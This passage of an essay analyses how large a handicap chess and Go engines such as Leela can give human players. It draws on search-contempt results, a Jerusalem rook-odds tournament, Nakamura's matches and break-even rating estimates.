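*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changes how the search treats the opponent's replies. (Chess programmers use "contempt" for a setting that treats the opponent as weaker.) The program searches its own moves as usual. When the opponent is to move, it searches the position normally for a fixed number of visits, then freezes the proportions in which it has tried each reply. Later visits choose replies in those proportions, even if deeper search has shown some of them to be blunders.

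Suppose the limit is 10 visits, and the search tries a natural capture 7 times and a quiet defence 3 times before it finds that the capture loses. An ordinary search would then choose the quiet defence on almost every further visit. Joshi's search keeps choosing the capture 70% of the time, so a move that sets this trap keeps much of its value.

Joshi compared the two searches by having Leela play a fixed opponent without its queen:

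| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, more computation eventually made the program worse at overcoming the handicap. This result, from one program, shows the difference between playing without errors and playing the best response to a particular opponent. Joshi reports that changing the search gained about 150 rating points against people online.

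*Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes the best test so far at a slow time control. On 29 November 2025, strong players at a Jerusalem club played Leela, which started most games a rook down. The humans had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move and could win prize money, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one graphics card. In the 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against players rated from 1900 to 2463. Its performance rating was 2321, the rating of a player expected to score the same against the same opponents in ordinary games. Most of the players were young and probably better than their ratings, so the figure may be too low.

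This version of Leela is only a rough best response, because its developers trained it against an imitation of people in general. It could in principle study one opponent's past games. It has also improved quickly. When the project introduced the rook-odds version, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* expected it to perform at 2300 to 2500 FIDE in rapid games. In Jerusalem it performed at 2417 against the titled players, who had far more time. Any handicap the program can give today is therefore a lower bound on what the best possible opponent could give.

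### How the side that is ahead loses less

The human can also reduce their total errors by exchanging pieces, which shortens the game and removes some of the ways to go wrong. All five human wins at rook odds in Jerusalem came from simplifying into a winning endgame. Kaufman argues that the side that is behind should avoid even exchanges, because trailing 8 units of material to 9 is better than trailing 4 to 5. Leela avoids such exchanges, and it often steers for closed positions where the opponent can't make progress without giving up some of the advantage.

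Simplifying still requires precise play. No human in Jerusalem won with less than 97% accuracy on Lichess's scale, which compares moves with an engine's, and some lost with 90 to 92%. According to the account of the tournament, Leela first reduced its deficit gradually, then its opponent made one serious error that made the game close, and further small errors let Leela win. The gradual gains didn't change the result before the serious error, but they probably made that error more likely.

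Players also learn to do better against these engines. In early 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games against the version that gives a queen for a knight. Grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is above 2700, came out ahead, 20 points to 14, after trailing at the end of his first day. He said that playing many fast games against the queen-odds version had helped him. The Lichess post *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes preparing a gambit line some 250 years old for the knight-odds version.

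Unlike a fixed program, a champion who loses a game to a trick will look for the refutation before the next one. The opponent best suited to beating a champion in a single game could therefore give a larger handicap than the best opponent could over a long match.

Safe play in Go loses more points on average, but the losses vary less. Suppose the champion in the earlier example can choose a cautious style that loses 30 points on average instead of 25, with a standard deviation of 6 instead of 12. At four stones, this cuts the perfect opponent's chance of winning from 3% to 0.2%, but at three stones it raises that chance from 28% to 36%. Caution helps only when the champion's lead from the handicap is comfortably larger than the average loss under cautious play, so the perfect opponent's win rate at large handicaps should fall faster than the table suggests.

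*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* says that many people expect structural advantages to outweigh differences in intelligence in a conflict, and that playing Leela adds some nuance to that intuition. It does not use the games as evidence on whether people could keep a capable AI system confined, which its author doubts for other reasons. The records are also biased in Leela's favour, since people who start winning tend to stop or choose a smaller advantage, while people who lose keep playing. One commenter, who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess, needed nine games to win one when Leela started without its bishops and knights. He won by trading pieces.

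### Why a weaker opponent can take so much more

A stronger player can give a weak opponent many more stones than it can give a champion, because the weak opponent makes most of the errors. Suppose a club player loses 100 points a game through errors, a champion 25 and a program 8. The program would then break even when giving the club player a handicap of 92 points, which is between seven and eight stones, or the champion 17 points. A perfect player could give each of them 8 more points, an increase of 9% for the club player and 47% for the champion.

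Go Magic's *The Twilight of the Gods* describes the same effect among humans. A 9 dan easily beats a 1 dan at nine stones but finds it much harder to beat a 6 dan at three, because, according to the book, the 6 dan knows how to use the stones. In the formula, a weak player who wastes a handicap stone adds most of its roughly 13 points to L, and so loses part of the handicap as soon as play begins.

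The Jerusalem report gives estimates of the FIDE rating at which a human would break even with Leela in slow chess games. The handicap values are scaled so that removing the pawn in front of the king's bishop counts as 1, and the value for two knights is twice the value for one.

| Missing from Leela's side | Approximate value | Break-even rating | Games in Jerusalem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | 2600 | 2 |
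| Rook | 4 | 2400 | 31 |
| Two knights | 6 | 2000 | 5 |

Across the three estimates, each extra pawn of handicap lowers the break-even rating by 200 points. But only the rook estimate has much evidence behind it. The knight estimate relies mainly on earlier experience, since Leela won both games at that handicap, against opponents rated 2463 and 2081. At two knights, Leela's measured performance was only 1743. The report discounts this result because three of the five games were against underrated children.

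Hikaru Nakamura's matches with Leela support the difference between knight odds and rook odds. He lost a blitz match at knight odds by 14 to 2, as The Spectator's *Man and machine* also reports, and another at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5. By the Elo formula, these scores put Leela about 340 points ahead at knight odds and 130 at rook odds, a difference of about 210. The matches were short, and Kaufman ran the second on a faster graphics card.

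Thinking time matters at least as much. At rook odds, Leela performed at 2909 in blitz against top-50 grandmasters, almost 600 points above its 2321 in Jerusalem. The report suggests that odds games widen the usual gap of about 500 points between blitz and slow chess. But Leela also performs better against stronger players, and its blitz performance was about 490 points above its 2417 against the titled players in Jerusalem, which is close to the usual gap.

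In slow games, a champion should break even at a handicap of less than a knight. If the break-even rating keeps rising by 200 points for each pawn taken off the handicap, Carlsen, who is rated 2804, would break even with Leela at about two pawns. The rating must rise faster at smaller handicaps, because at this rate it would reach only 3200 at no handicap, and the best engines are far stronger than that. If it rose evenly from 2600 at a knight to Stockfish's rating of about 3650 at no handicap, Carlsen would break even at closer to two and a half pawns.

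An older rule, from Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), gives a much flatter line, with each point of material worth about 70 rating points. If a 2600-rated player breaks even at knight odds, this rule implies that Carlsen would break even at almost no handicap. That can't be right, since champions lose to engines on equal terms. The rule probably works only for the large handicaps that weaker players take. No champion has played a slow match against Leela at a handicap of two or three pawns, so even the better estimate is an extrapolation.
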